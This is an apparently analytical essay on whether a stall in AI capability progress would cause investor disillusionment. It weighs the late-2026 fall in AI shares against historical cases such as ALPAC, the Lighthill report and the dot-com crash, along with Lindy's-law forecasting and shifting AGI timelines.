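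That morning the Nasdaq-100, which covers the largest companies on the exchange, briefly fell 20% below its record close. A close that low would have met the usual definition of a bear market, but the index recovered from 24,910 to about 26,047 by the end of the day (The Business Times, *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide*, 2026).

Anthropic went public during the fall, selling its shares at $83. Trading began on 19 November, and the shares closed that day at $97.17, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day*. On 25 November the price touched $73.85, 11% below the offer price. It then rose for six sessions in a row and reached a record of more than $122 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

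The recovery elsewhere was weaker. On Friday 4 December the Nasdaq composite fell 2.4% to 24,187, and chip shares fell 6.4%, according to RTTNews' *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute To Significant Weakness On Wall Street* (2026). Nvidia lost 7.8%. Oracle, which is building data centres for OpenAI, lost 9.4% and closed at its lowest price since May 2023. The Nasdaq was still 7% above its November low and about 4% up on the year. Joseph Brusuelas, an economist at the consulting firm RSM, said in NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls Data* that the AI bubble was "deflating" and had not burst. Two months of lower prices with a partial recovery don't yet amount to a disillusionment phase.

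### The causes that reporters gave

Debt and spending come up in almost every account. CNA describes growing concern about an expansion increasingly funded by bond sales, and analysts quoted in the Daily Sabah doubt that the profits will justify the cost. This explanation fits the pattern of losses well. Head Topics' *AI Debt Selloff Highlights Risks in Data Center Projects* summarises a Reuters analysis of how much the spread (the extra yield that lenders demand over a safe benchmark) had widened on 110 bonds in three months. The median increase was 1.18 percentage points for data-centre projects and 5.57 points for CoreWeave, but only 0.15 points for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

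The most popular explanation for the fall on 5 November is the midterm elections two days earlier. Voters had approved dozens of limits on data centres, and Democratic gains made stricter regulation more likely. The Dow Jones index rose 3% the day after the vote, which slightly weakens this explanation. But the other news on 5 November was good and doesn't explain the selling. Fewer Americans had filed for unemployment benefits, and the yield on government bonds fell.

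Inflation and tariffs mattered mostly later in the month. On 25 November the US government reported that prices were rising at 3.8% a year, and the White House proposed tariffs on imports from 14 trading partners. Investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December. As the valuation example shows, raising the discount rate by one percentage point can lower the value of a fast-growing company by 13%, even if nobody changes their view of AI.

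Nvidia had problems of its own. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, and The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs* reports that he returned within days. Nvidia had just announced strong earnings, but its shares fell 14% on 20 November after a report that the US securities regulator was examining its accounting. In December the company postponed its quarterly filing, and senators questioned Huang in public.

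Neither these reporters nor the analysts they quoted named a stall in capability as a cause. Richard Saperstein of Treasury Partners came fairly close when he spoke of an AI repricing in Asianet Newsable's *Nasdaq 100 Ends Worst Week Since 2020, S&P 500 In Correction Territory*, but the slowdowns he listed were in data-centre construction, funding and earnings.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 4 December that OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months and was nearly 20% below its internal target, largely because of the "lackluster debut" of GPT-6.2. In this case, a disappointing model did lead to weak sales, and the weak sales led to falling shares. But GPT-6, released only in September, had brought a surge in sales, and GPT-6.2 scored higher than its predecessor on most tests. It is more likely that OpenAI made a product people didn't enjoy using than that scaling had stalled.

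Anthropic's shares support this. dpa-AFX's *Aktien New York* (2026) reports that they set another record on the day of the OpenAI story, while most other AI shares fell. Investors who believed that all models had stopped improving would probably not have bought the developer that depends most on new ones. But the price doesn't depend only on confidence. Mint points out that Anthropic may join the Nasdaq-100 in December, which would require funds that track the index to buy its shares. Early investors and staff can sell only in stages over the next year, which limits the supply for now.

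Some of the December selling even came from fear that AI would become too capable. Bitcoin fell nearly 12% at one point on 4 December, and NDTV Profit links its decline that month to worries that AI and quantum computing could break the encryption that protects digital assets.

Even so, many investors may have suspected a stall and given reporters other reasons. Newspapers explain price movements after the event, and nobody can check the explanations. But a general loss of faith in AI progress should have hit Anthropic at least as hard as CoreWeave. Two months into the fall, Anthropic's shares were about 45% above their offer price, while CoreWeave's lenders wanted 17.5% interest a year.

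### How falling shares could slow AI down

The fall could still help cause a stall. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money, so companies cancel data centres, computing power grows more slowly, and models improve more slowly. That would disappoint investors again and push prices lower.

The first link has already appeared. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reported on 9 November that some banks that had been eager to fund AI projects a few weeks earlier were now reluctant, even when companies such as Google or Anthropic guaranteed the deal. Two sources said the change came within days of the fall in shares. Banks were also reluctant because their loan books were full, so they might have lent somewhat less even if shares had not fallen.

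Raising money by selling new shares has also become more expensive. Business Standard reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion this way and that Meta is considering raising $95 billion. With its share price 35% below the midyear level, Alphabet would have to issue 54% more shares to raise the same amount (1 ÷ 0.65 = 1.54). OpenAI, which isn't publicly traded, cut the size of its latest funding round and lowered the valuation it sought to $1.25 trillion.

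AI companies can still raise money, however. Anthropic raised more than $80 billion in the worst week of the fall in AI shares. CoreWeave intends to avoid unsecured borrowing at current yields through 2027 and instead take out loans backed by its Nvidia chips, at 7% to 7.5%. Interest on $10 billion would then be at most $750 million a year, compared with $1.75 billion on unsecured debt at 17.5%. Head Topics reports that such a loan should cover more than 90% of the related capital spending. Lenders will still finance chips, then, provided they can seize them if the borrower fails.

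Data-centre projects have been cancelled or delayed, but mostly too early for the fall in shares to be the cause. 정 relays a count of at least 47 large US projects that developers delayed or withdrew, or that failed to win approval, between January and mid-October. The main causes were power, permits and the burden of financing. Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, when chip shares were setting records. Goldman Sachs expects only about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 to open on time, and about 50% of that planned for 2028. So far, these delays have probably helped to bring shares down, as Saperstein suggested.

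Lenders have also paused several billion dollars of data-centre loans in Asia. The Straits Times attributes the pause to new US limits on chip exports that made lending to some borrowers legally risky, not to doubts about AI.

The damage would most likely spread through OpenAI. It has committed to buy around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, 15 times its annualised revenue. Oracle and Nvidia count on it as a customer, and chipmakers often guarantee the loans and leases of the companies that buy their chips. If OpenAI cut its orders, its suppliers would lose revenue just as lenders called on their guarantees. The European Central Bank has warned that such circular links make AI debt harder to assess. OpenAI's cash of more than $130 billion makes a sudden default unlikely, but would cover less than a fifth of its commitments.

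Nobody has yet observed the fall slowing growth in computing power, let alone progress in models. In late October, Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expected its capex to increase significantly. The four big companies' free cash flow over the past year was still positive, so they could repeat that year's capex without borrowing if they gave up dividends and share buybacks where necessary. They would struggle to pay for the increase to a trillion dollars from their own income.

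A complete loss of outside funding would therefore be more likely to flatten capex than to end it. On the earlier estimates, flat capex would reduce progress to roughly 4 to 8 ECI points a year, a slowdown rather than a stall. The slowdown would also arrive late, because most of the large sites due in 2027 are already funded. A bank's refusal to lend now would mainly reduce computing power from about 2028.

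The October guidance came before the worst of the fall. The four companies will next report in late January and early February 2027, and their plans for the year will be the first good evidence of whether lower share prices have reduced how much computing power they intend to build.

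## Whether a stall would bring disillusionment: the record of earlier technologies

AI shares fell in late 2026 although nobody had shown that scaling had stalled, so investors can lose confidence for other reasons. Investors have also pulled money out of a technology that was still improving quickly, and chipmakers got through a real stall in the mid-2000s with little harm. People who expect a stall to bring disillusionment usually point to history, especially the two AI winters.

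### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated Russian into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words, and the researchers had chosen the 49 sentences beforehand. The press treated the problem as nearly solved. US government agencies, which wanted to read Soviet science, spent about $20 million on machine translation over the following decade. The agencies then set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs, to judge the results.

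Pierce (1965), in a text for the committee, defined machine translation as producing useful text without human translation or editing. By that definition, nobody had translated a general scientific text by machine, and he saw no immediate prospect of it. After eight years of work, the Georgetown team still needed people to correct the computer's output. The corrected translations took slightly longer than ordinary human ones and cost more.

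So quality had nearly stalled, at least by the standard the researchers had set themselves. The committee also found that the government already had more translators than it needed, which meant even a much better program would have saved little money. ALPAC (1966) recommended supporting basic research on language and tools to help human translators.

Funders withdrew from machine translation within about a year of the ALPAC report. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few US institutions still had projects, among them the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial US funding for some twenty years and made interest in machine translation almost shameful.

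A few translation systems survived because they were used for less demanding work. The US Air Force used a program called Systran from 1970 to get rough translations of Russian documents, and from 1977 a Canadian program translated weather forecasts, which have a small vocabulary and repeat the same phrases. ALPAC had paid little attention to uses like these, where an imperfect translation is good enough.

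This is the best historical support for the claim that a stall leads to disillusionment. But a handful of government agencies paid for almost all the research, so one committee could end most of it.

### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to review AI research. His 1973 report concluded that no part of the field had achieved what its researchers had promised. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at each step, it must search a million sequences to plan six steps ahead and a trillion to plan twelve. A computer a thousand times faster could therefore plan only three more steps ahead in the same time.

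That was a real limit on the search methods of the time. AI researchers disputed the verdict in a televised debate, and John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, later wrote that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. But they had no general solution, and nobody in the 1970s was increasing computing power fourfold a year to counter it.

British funding shrank quickly, and research continued at only a few universities, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. Large-scale funding returned in 1983, when the government started a £350 million computing programme. It did so because it feared a rival programme in Japan, not because anyone had solved Lighthill's problem.

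American funding fell at about the same time, partly for an unrelated reason. A 1969 law required the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to fund work with a military purpose instead of open-ended research. By 1974, AI researchers found it hard to get grants. DARPA was also disappointed with its speech recognition projects, although a system called Harpy came close to meeting the original goals in 1976.

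The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that this period was a winter. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, years usually considered the worst. The cuts hit a few large laboratories while the rest of the field kept growing. So funding can fall while interest grows, and a drop in one laboratory's budget would be weak evidence of a general loss of faith.

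### Expert systems and Lisp machines

An expert system is a program that applies rules drawn from interviews with specialists. The best-known example, XCON, worked out which parts a customer's computer order required, and reportedly saved the manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation $40 million over six years. By 1985, companies around the world were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI, mostly on their own AI departments. Many of them bought Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run the programming language Lisp.

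Expert systems became harder to extend as they grew, because each new rule could conflict with any existing rule. A system with 1,000 rules has about 500,000 pairs of rules that could conflict, and one with 10,000 has about 50 million. The systems also couldn't learn, and they made absurd mistakes when a case fell outside their rules. By the early 1990s, companies found that even successful systems, including XCON, cost too much to maintain.

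Lisp machines failed sooner and for a different reason. By 1987, ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems could run Lisp well at a lower price. Customers stopped buying the specialized machines, and a market worth about half a billion dollars collapsed in a year. The lower price was reason enough to switch, whether or not buyers thought AI had stalled.

The same could happen to AI developers if open models caught up after a stall. An outsider looking only at the developers' revenue would see a collapse, even though customers were getting the same work done for less money.

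### Internet and telecoms shares, 2000 to 2002

The Nasdaq composite fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. The Economist's 2024 article *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* counts 135 large internet companies that failed after the crash. Many had depended on investors for cash. The magazine *Barron's* reported in March 2000 that 51 of 207 internet companies were likely to run out of money within a year, so they could survive only if investors stayed enthusiastic.

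The internet itself kept improving. The share of American adults who went online rose from about half in 2000 to about 60% in 2002, and faster connections replaced telephone modems. Amazon's revenue grew from $2.8 billion to $3.9 billion over the same two years, although its shares lost more than 90% of their value from peak to low.

Investors had got the rate of growth wrong. In the late 1990s, telecoms executives and even government officials repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.6-fold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman found that it was roughly doubling each year. Over three years, traffic would grow eightfold at the real rate and about 2,000-fold at the claimed one. A company that had borrowed to lay cables for 2,000-fold growth went bankrupt when traffic grew eightfold, even though eightfold growth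 in three years is very fast.

The fibre-optic cables outlasted the companies that laid them. The Economist notes that they became the infrastructure for today's internet. AI data centres would leave less of lasting value, because such cables can last for decades, while Alphabet expects its servers to last about six years. If a crash left AI chips idle for five years, they would lose most of their value before demand caught up.

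### The end of Dennard scaling

For three decades, chip designers relied on a rule that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM published in 1974. The power that a transistor uses is proportional to:

C × V² × f

C is the transistor's capacitance (how much charge it moves when it switches), V is the voltage, and f is the number of times it switches per second. If designers shrink every dimension by a factor of k and lower the voltage by the same factor, C falls by a factor of k and V² by a factor of k², while f can rise by a factor of k. Each transistor then uses 1/k² as much power, and k² times as many fit in the same area, so the chip gets faster and more complex without producing more heat.

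In the mid-2000s, designers could no longer lower the voltage much, because at very low voltages transistors leak current even when they are switched off. If the voltage stays fixed as transistors shrink, the fall in capacitance and the rise in clock frequency cancel out, so each transistor uses as much power as before. Each generation usually shrank transistors' dimensions by a factor of 1.4, which fit about twice as many on a chip, so the heat would have doubled each time.

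Processor clock speeds rose from about 0.2 gigahertz in 1995 to 3.8 in 2004. Intel cancelled its planned 4-gigahertz processor in October 2004, and progress measured by clock speed stalled. Two decades later, most processors still run at 3 to 6 gigahertz.

The stall in clock speeds did not lead to disillusionment. Intel's revenue rose from $34 billion in 2004 to $39 billion in 2005. Manufacturers could still make transistors smaller, so they put several processors, or cores, on each chip. This helped less than faster clock speeds had, because programmers had to split their programs among the cores. If a fifth of a program can't be split, it can run at most five times faster, however many cores it uses. Graphics processors went furthest, with hundreds and later thousands of small cores, and they turned out to suit neural networks extremely well.

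The chip industry was helped by having another quantity that was still growing fast, the number of transistors, and by Intel's ability to pay for the change of direction out of its profits. Language-model developers were in a similar position in late 2024, when pre-training gave disappointing results and they turned to reasoning training. It is much less certain that they have another such quantity to turn to next.

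These five cases are a small sample, skewed toward collapses because people remember those better than quiet disappointments. But they are enough to show that a stall is neither necessary nor sufficient for a collapse.

### Evidence on the hype cycle

The hype cycle offers a more general forecast of a peak, a trough and a recovery. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for this pattern in Gartner's own technology databases and found that the data did not fit it consistently. They suggest keeping the idea of hype but not necessarily the curve. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013), a study of internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, also found that the pattern varies a lot between technologies.

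In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's charts. Speech recognition looked almost finished on the first chart, from 1995, but took decades longer to mature. Another entry, "emergent computing", disappeared.

The Economist extended his work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the full sequence of excitement, despondency and widespread adoption. It also estimated that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough never rise again. If both estimates cover the same technologies, about half of them enter the trough (0.2 ÷ 0.4), with roughly 20% of the total recovering and 30% not. The other half never enter it. Cloud computing and solar power, for example, grew without a bust.

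These percentages are weak evidence because Gartner's analysts place each technology by judgement. The Economist quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, calling the result "vibe-based data". Still, the percentages support neither the popular claim that a trough must come nor the claim that a recovery must follow it.

BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025) reports that Gartner placed generative AI in the "trough of disillusionment" in August 2025, after finding that fewer than 30% of AI leaders thought their chief executives were satisfied with the results. Gartner (2025) put AI agents at the "peak of inflated expectations" on the same chart. In January 2026, Gartner (2026) expected AI to remain in the trough throughout the year and forecast that worldwide spending on AI would rise by 44% to $2.52 trillion. In May, Gartner (2026) raised the forecast to $2.59 trillion.

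A year in which purchases rise by almost half is not a disillusionment phase by the definition used here. A stall did not cause the poor mood either, since the ECI record was rising throughout. Gartner's trough seems to describe how corporate buyers feel about their projects, while much of the money comes from elsewhere. More than half of the increase in the January forecast ($401 billion of $771 billion) was for infrastructure that technology companies build ahead of demand, and in May Gartner thought that ordinary businesses had not yet used their full spending power.

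The placement also depends on which product Gartner is assessing. Hwang, a reporter at Digital Today, describes a 2026 chart of 30 generative AI technologies, none of which had reached the "plateau of productivity". Applications such as coding assistants were on the slope leading up to it, and more than half of their target market used them. In July, Gartner expected chatbots such as ChatGPT to reach the plateau soon, according to *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026). Yet Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* still places agents at the peak, although chatbots and agents run on the same models.

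Agents could well enter a trough of disillusionment next, whether or not scaling stalls. Gartner (2026) forecast in October that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. It also found that companies now worry less about what the models can do than about whether applications are reliable and pay for themselves.

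### How often steep rises in share prices end in a crash

Share prices provide better data than hype charts. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) tested the economist Eugene Fama's claim that nobody can identify bubbles in advance. They searched US data since 1928 for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to exclude industries that were only recovering from a slump. They found 40 such episodes and defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% within the next two years.

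Twenty-one of the 40 (53%) crashed. Advisor Perspectives' *Is It Possible to Identify Bubbles* (2017) puts the chance of a crash in a randomly chosen two-year period at 14%. The risk rose with the size of the boom, from 20% after a gain of 50 percentage points over the market to 80% after a gain of 150 points.

Forty episodes is a small sample, and many of them belong to the same few booms. For example, software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment count as four cases, although all were part of the internet bubble. Even if the 40 were independent, the true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 68%.

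Industries whose prices had risen steeply had a high risk of a crash, but Greenwood and colleagues found that on average they did about as well as the market over the next two years, because those that didn't crash often kept climbing. Health shares, for example, doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then gained more than 65% a year for three years. Even in the episodes that ended in a crash, prices rose another 30% on average, over about six months, before they peaked. A sceptic who correctly bet on a crash could therefore have lost a lot of money before it came.

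Booms were more likely to end in a crash if prices had become more volatile, the rise had accelerated, companies had issued many new shares, or the shares of young companies had risen more than those of old ones. In the US data, sales growth did not help to distinguish the booms that crashed from those that didn't. This weakens the argument that AI shares are safe because revenue is growing quickly.

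In late November 2026, chip shares were more than 43% below their June record, past the study's threshold for a crash, even though models were improving. The study can't show how much a stall would add to the risk of a crash, because its data cover prices and company accounts but not whether a technology was still getting better.

### Why a stall might bring disillusionment

The strongest reason to expect disillusionment is that investors and lenders have already paid for progress that hasn't happened yet. In the earlier valuation example, an AI developer lost almost two-thirds of its value when its growth dropped from 50% to 20% a year, although 20% would be excellent in most industries. Growth only has to fall short of the plan to cause disillusionment, as the growth of internet traffic did in 2000.

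OpenAI has committed to spending around $750 billion on computing. If its revenue stayed at about $50 billion a year from 2027 to 2030, it would take in $200 billion, just over a quarter of that sum. To cover the full amount from revenue and existing cash, it would have to increase revenue by about 51% a year for four years, and even that would leave nothing for salaries.

OpenAI could also raise new money or renegotiate with its suppliers. But investors would be least willing to provide money after a stall, and any savings from renegotiating would reduce the suppliers' revenue.

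### Why it might not

The main argument against expecting disillusionment is that companies have barely begun to use existing models. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, 22% of firms reported using AI in July 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier. According to Gartner, only 17% of organisations had deployed agents, while more than 60% expected to do so within two years. Even if models stopped improving, most firms could still gain a good deal by adopting today's versions and learning to use them well.

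This argument is convincing about use but less so about revenue. At the recent pace, the share of firms using AI would rise from 22% to 28% in a year. If new users spent as much as existing ones, revenue would grow by 27%, about half the rate that OpenAI needs. Existing users would have to supply the rest by spending more, for example on agents. If the share of organisations using agents rose from 17% to 60% in two years, the number using them would grow by 88% a year, more than enough. But that rise depends on organisations doing what they say they intend to do, and Gartner itself expects companies to cancel many of the projects.

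Revenue is also far larger than in earlier AI booms and comes from many more customers. Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about $117 billion a year, whereas US agencies spent $20 million on machine translation over a decade. No committee could persuade all these customers to leave at once. They can judge for themselves whether a model is worth its price, and a stall would not make the models they already use less valuable to them.

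A stall would also make models cheaper. Developers use much of their computing power for research and training. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, but only about $2 billion of that was for running models for users. A laboratory that stopped trying to build better models could cut most of the rest, or use the chips to serve more customers. But it would do this only if it believed its competitors had stalled too, since otherwise it would fall behind.

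Lower costs would help customers more than shareholders, because once several companies sold equally good models, competition would force them to pass on most of the savings. Customers would then use AI more while paying less for each task, as happened with internet connections after 2000. That would be good for the technology, but it wouldn't be enough for a developer that needs its revenue to grow by half every year.

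### What decides the outcome

The outcome of a stall seems to depend mostly on four conditions: whether the existing product pays for itself, how much future growth investors have already paid for, how many independent sources the money comes from, and whether developers have another way to improve the technology.

| Outcome | Conditions | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Funding collapse | Customers won't pay what existing models cost to run, a few funders supply most of the money, and no other method is ready | Machine translation after 1966 |
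| Repricing | Customers keep paying, but investors and lenders had counted on much faster growth | Internet and telecoms shares, 2000 to 2002 |
| Quiet maturing | Investors expect modest growth, debts are small, and developers can still improve price, speed or reliability | Processors after 2004 |

Machine translation met none of the conditions that help protect a technology from a funding collapse. Language models do much better on the first, because customers already pay tens of billions of dollars a year for them. Prices would fall after a stall, but customers who have built their work around AI would still need someone to run the models.

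The second condition is the weak point. As long as developers have financial commitments many times their revenue, a stall would probably bankrupt some companies that borrowed heavily and cause a lasting fall in share prices and hiring. That would count as disillusionment even if the number of users kept rising. Research would probably suffer more than use, because laboratories fund large training runs in the hope of better models and would have little reason to continue if the models stopped improving.

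The speed of the slowdown matters too. If progress slowed over several years, as it might if money limited computing power after 2028, companies would have time to sign smaller contracts and pay down debt. A sudden stop in 2027 would leave them with contracts that assumed rapid gains until 2030.

The fall in AI shares may have slightly changed the odds that a stall would bring disillusionment. If lenders stay cautious and developers scale back their commitments, a later stall would cause smaller losses, and the technology would be more likely to mature quietly. But a stall would do more damage than it would today if borrowing picks up again and annual capital spending passes a trillion dollars.

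## Why the date cannot be forecast closely

Forecasting when a stall would bring disillusionment means estimating three things: when gains stop, how long the data take to show it, and how long before enough investors, lenders and customers act. The delay in detection is the easiest to estimate. The simple alarm on the ECI would detect a full stop in about two to five months, and a halving of the pace in five to ten. Reasonable guesses about when gains will stop differ by decades. The third delay can be negative, because people may sell before a stall has begun.

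### Lindy's law

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander offers a default forecast for people who distrust every model of AI progress. It is Lindy's law, under which a trend that has lasted T years will last at least t more with this probability:

T/(T + t)

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made the same formula famous in 1993 with an argument about random timing. If a trend is observed at a random moment, the fraction of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend that has lasted T years will last at least t more only if that fraction is at most T/(T + t), and the probability of that is also T/(T + t).

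The physicist Carlton Caves retells the origin of the rule in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that he had a 50% chance of visiting during the middle half of its life. At the start of that half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end, a third as long. He therefore gave it a 50% chance of lasting between two years and eight months and 24 years more. It came down 20 years after his visit.

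Alexander dates the start of the AI trend to 2019, which makes it about seven years old. Its chance of ending within two years is then 2/9, or 22%. The median forecast is seven more years, and the middle half of outcomes runs from 2.3 to 21 more years. These figures depend heavily on the starting date, which he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

| Clock starts | Age of the trend | Chance of an end within two years | Median time left | Middle half of outcomes |
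|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests | 14 years | 13% | 14 years | 4.7 to 42 years |
| 2019, the usual start of the scaling era | 7 years | 22% | 7 years | 2.3 to 21 years |
| September 2024, the first reasoning model | 2.2 years | 48% | 2.2 years | 0.7 to 6.6 years |

The trend's start date is 2019 if reasoning models continued the old trend, or 2024 if they began a new one. Lindy's law doesn't determine which date is right, but using 2024 instead of 2019 more than doubles the estimated chance that the trend will end by late 2028.

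The rule also gives the chance of any change in trend, which is higher than the chance of a stall. The ECI trend changed in 2024 because progress nearly doubled in speed. The 22% therefore includes the chance of another acceleration and the chance of a slowdown well short of a stall.

The forecast date moves later as the trend continues. In 2022, when the trend was three years old, the median date for its end was 2025. That median is now 2033. It equals the current year plus the trend's age, so each year the trend survives makes it two years later.

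### Why "on average" misleads

Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average". Seven years is the median under his formula, but the mean is infinite. The mean is the sum of the chances of surviving each further year, and those chances, T/(T + t), shrink so slowly that the sum grows without limit. For a seven-year-old trend, the sum is 19 years if one stops counting after 100 years, 35 after 1,000 and 83 after a million.

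A version of Lindy's law with a finite mean does exist. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien civilisations might last, shows that the expected remaining life can be finite and proportional to age only if long lifetimes are rarer than in Gott's version. For the mean to equal the present age, the chance of surviving t more years has to be the square of Gott's figure:

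(T/(T + t))²

With T at seven years, the chance of an end within two years then rises to 40%, and the median remaining time falls to 2.9 years. A reader who took "on average" literally would get almost twice the 22% risk that Alexander gives for those two years. His figure is based on the median, which he uses correctly elsewhere in the essay.

### When ignorance is a good enough model

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that the random-timing argument doesn't justify Gott's forecasts. The argument holds for someone who knows a trend is in progress but not how old it is. Someone who knows its age should start from how long such trends tend to last, rule out every lifetime shorter than the present age, and base the forecast on the remaining lifetimes. If a trend were certain to last ten years, a person who found it at age seven would know that it had three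 years left, and using Gott's formula would make the forecast worse.

In 1996, Gott applied his rule to the Chicago White Sox, who hadn't won baseball's World Series since 1917. He was 95% confident that they would next win between 1999 and 5077, and his rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Caves calculates that giving each of 30 teams an equal chance every year would have made it 26%. The White Sox won in 2005. A single win proves little, but the second estimate was clearly better founded because it took into account the number of teams.

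Caves accepts the formula for things with no identifiable time scale. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives a better reason for it than random timing. If nobody knows how fragile a thing was to begin with, its age can predict a longer future even if it never becomes more durable. Suppose half of all technological trends have a 5% chance of ending each year and the other half have a 50% chance. A new trend has a 27.5% chance of ending in its first year. After seven years nearly all the fragile trends have ended, so a surviving trend is probably one of the durable ones, and its chance of ending in the next year is about 5.5%.

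That is a fair argument for taking AI's record seriously, but it is weaker if the risk of a stall rises steeply. It may, because each further year of scaling at the present rate costs several times as much as the last.

### Forecasts from known inputs

Developers' demand for text, chips and money is growing at roughly known rates toward estimated limits, most of which fall between 2028 and the early 2030s. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, calls 2028 to 2032 a potentially make-or-break period because AI has grown by taking chips, electricity and technical staff from other uses, and by 2032 there won't be much left to take.

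Because growth is exponential, an analyst can be badly wrong about the size of a limit and still come fairly close to its date. If the need for text doubles every year, finding twice as much usable text postpones the limit by only one year. Epoch AI's range for the largest training run that power supplies would allow in 2030 was a hundredfold wide, but at fourfold annual growth that difference amounts to 3.3 years.

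This gives only the date of a slowdown. On the earlier estimates, progress would continue at 4 to 8 ECI points a year after growth in computing power slowed. A stall would also require better algorithms to stop helping and no new training method to appear, and nobody has a time scale for either.

Input models and Lindy's law also imply different patterns of risk over time. Under Lindy's law, a trend is most at risk now and gets safer with age. The inputs suggest low risk in 2027, when most of the large sites already have funding, and higher risk afterwards. Suppose an analyst estimates that the present pace, if it has lasted until then, has a 5% chance of ending in 2027, 10% in 2028 and 20% in each of the next four years. The chance that it will have ended is then 14.5% by the end of 2028 and 65% by the end of 2032, compared with 22% and 46% under Lindy's law.

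These yearly figures are guesses chosen to fit the dates of the limits, but their pattern seems more believable than one in which the danger is already fading. Even if the guesses are right, the most likely year, 2029, has only a 17% chance, so a forecast of 2029 would probably be wrong.

### How expert forecasts have moved

Forecasts by people who follow the field closely have also been unstable. Most are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, rather than the date of a stall. But they depend on the same judgement about how long rapid gains will continue.

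At the start of 2025, soon after the first reasoning models came out, the forecasting site Metaculus put the arrival of AGI in July 2031. By January 2026 the date had slipped by more than two years, to November 2033. In late July 2026, Metaculus's own list of questions showed October 2032, so almost half of that delay had been reversed in about six months.

Wiblin attributes the longer forecasts of 2025 mostly to disappointment with reasoning models. People had hoped that training on mathematics and code would also make models good at messier work, such as organising an event, but it mostly didn't. More than two-thirds of the improvement seemed to come from letting models think for longer, which costs money with every answer. The forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, also found that they had not accounted for improvements getting harder to find. Correcting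 this pushed their dates back by one to two years.

Expectations about AGI timelines had begun to reverse before Wiblin (2026) finished explaining them. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he says the January episode might be the worst-timed thing he has ever published. 80,000 Hours (2026) reissued the episode as an article with a note that many experts had since begun predicting an imminent intelligence explosion.

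The main cause was Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which many programmers found good enough to work on a substantial project unsupervised. In October, Andrej Karpathy had called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin also dropped much of his worry about thinking time, because an analysis by Redwood Research found that the cost of running models on METR's tasks had stayed at about 3% of the cost of a person. He shortened his forecast by about a year.

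Meanwhile, the frontier advanced by about 14 ECI points a year, much more steadily than opinion changed. Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, and some of this evidence was important. But they inferred too much about the next decade from a disappointing product launch and a few months of clumsy agents, and then from a few months of good agents.

Some specialists now say they have little evidence to base forecasts on. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who works on AI governance for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity in March 2026 that forecasts of one to four years for transformative AI were consistent with existing trends. He added that people no longer have strong quantitative indicators against its arriving soon "and are flying blind". If experts can't agree within several years on when AI will reach a given level, they are unlikely to predict the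 quarter in which progress will stall before that level.

### Zeira: investors learn the limit by reaching it

The time between a stall and a fall in confidence depends on what investors know and what they expect each other to do. *Informational overshooting, booms, and crashes* (Zeira, 1997; journal version 1999) shows how prices can crash even if every investor is rational and has the same information.

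He starts with a share whose dividend grows at a steady rate until some unknown date and then stays level. Investors know everything except that date. They are indifferent to risk, so the price equals the expected dividends discounted at the interest rate. Each month of further growth rules out the earliest possible end dates, so investors expect a later end and higher dividends, and the price rises. When growth stops, investors learn the date and rule out all the later ones at once, so the price falls to the value of a level dividend.

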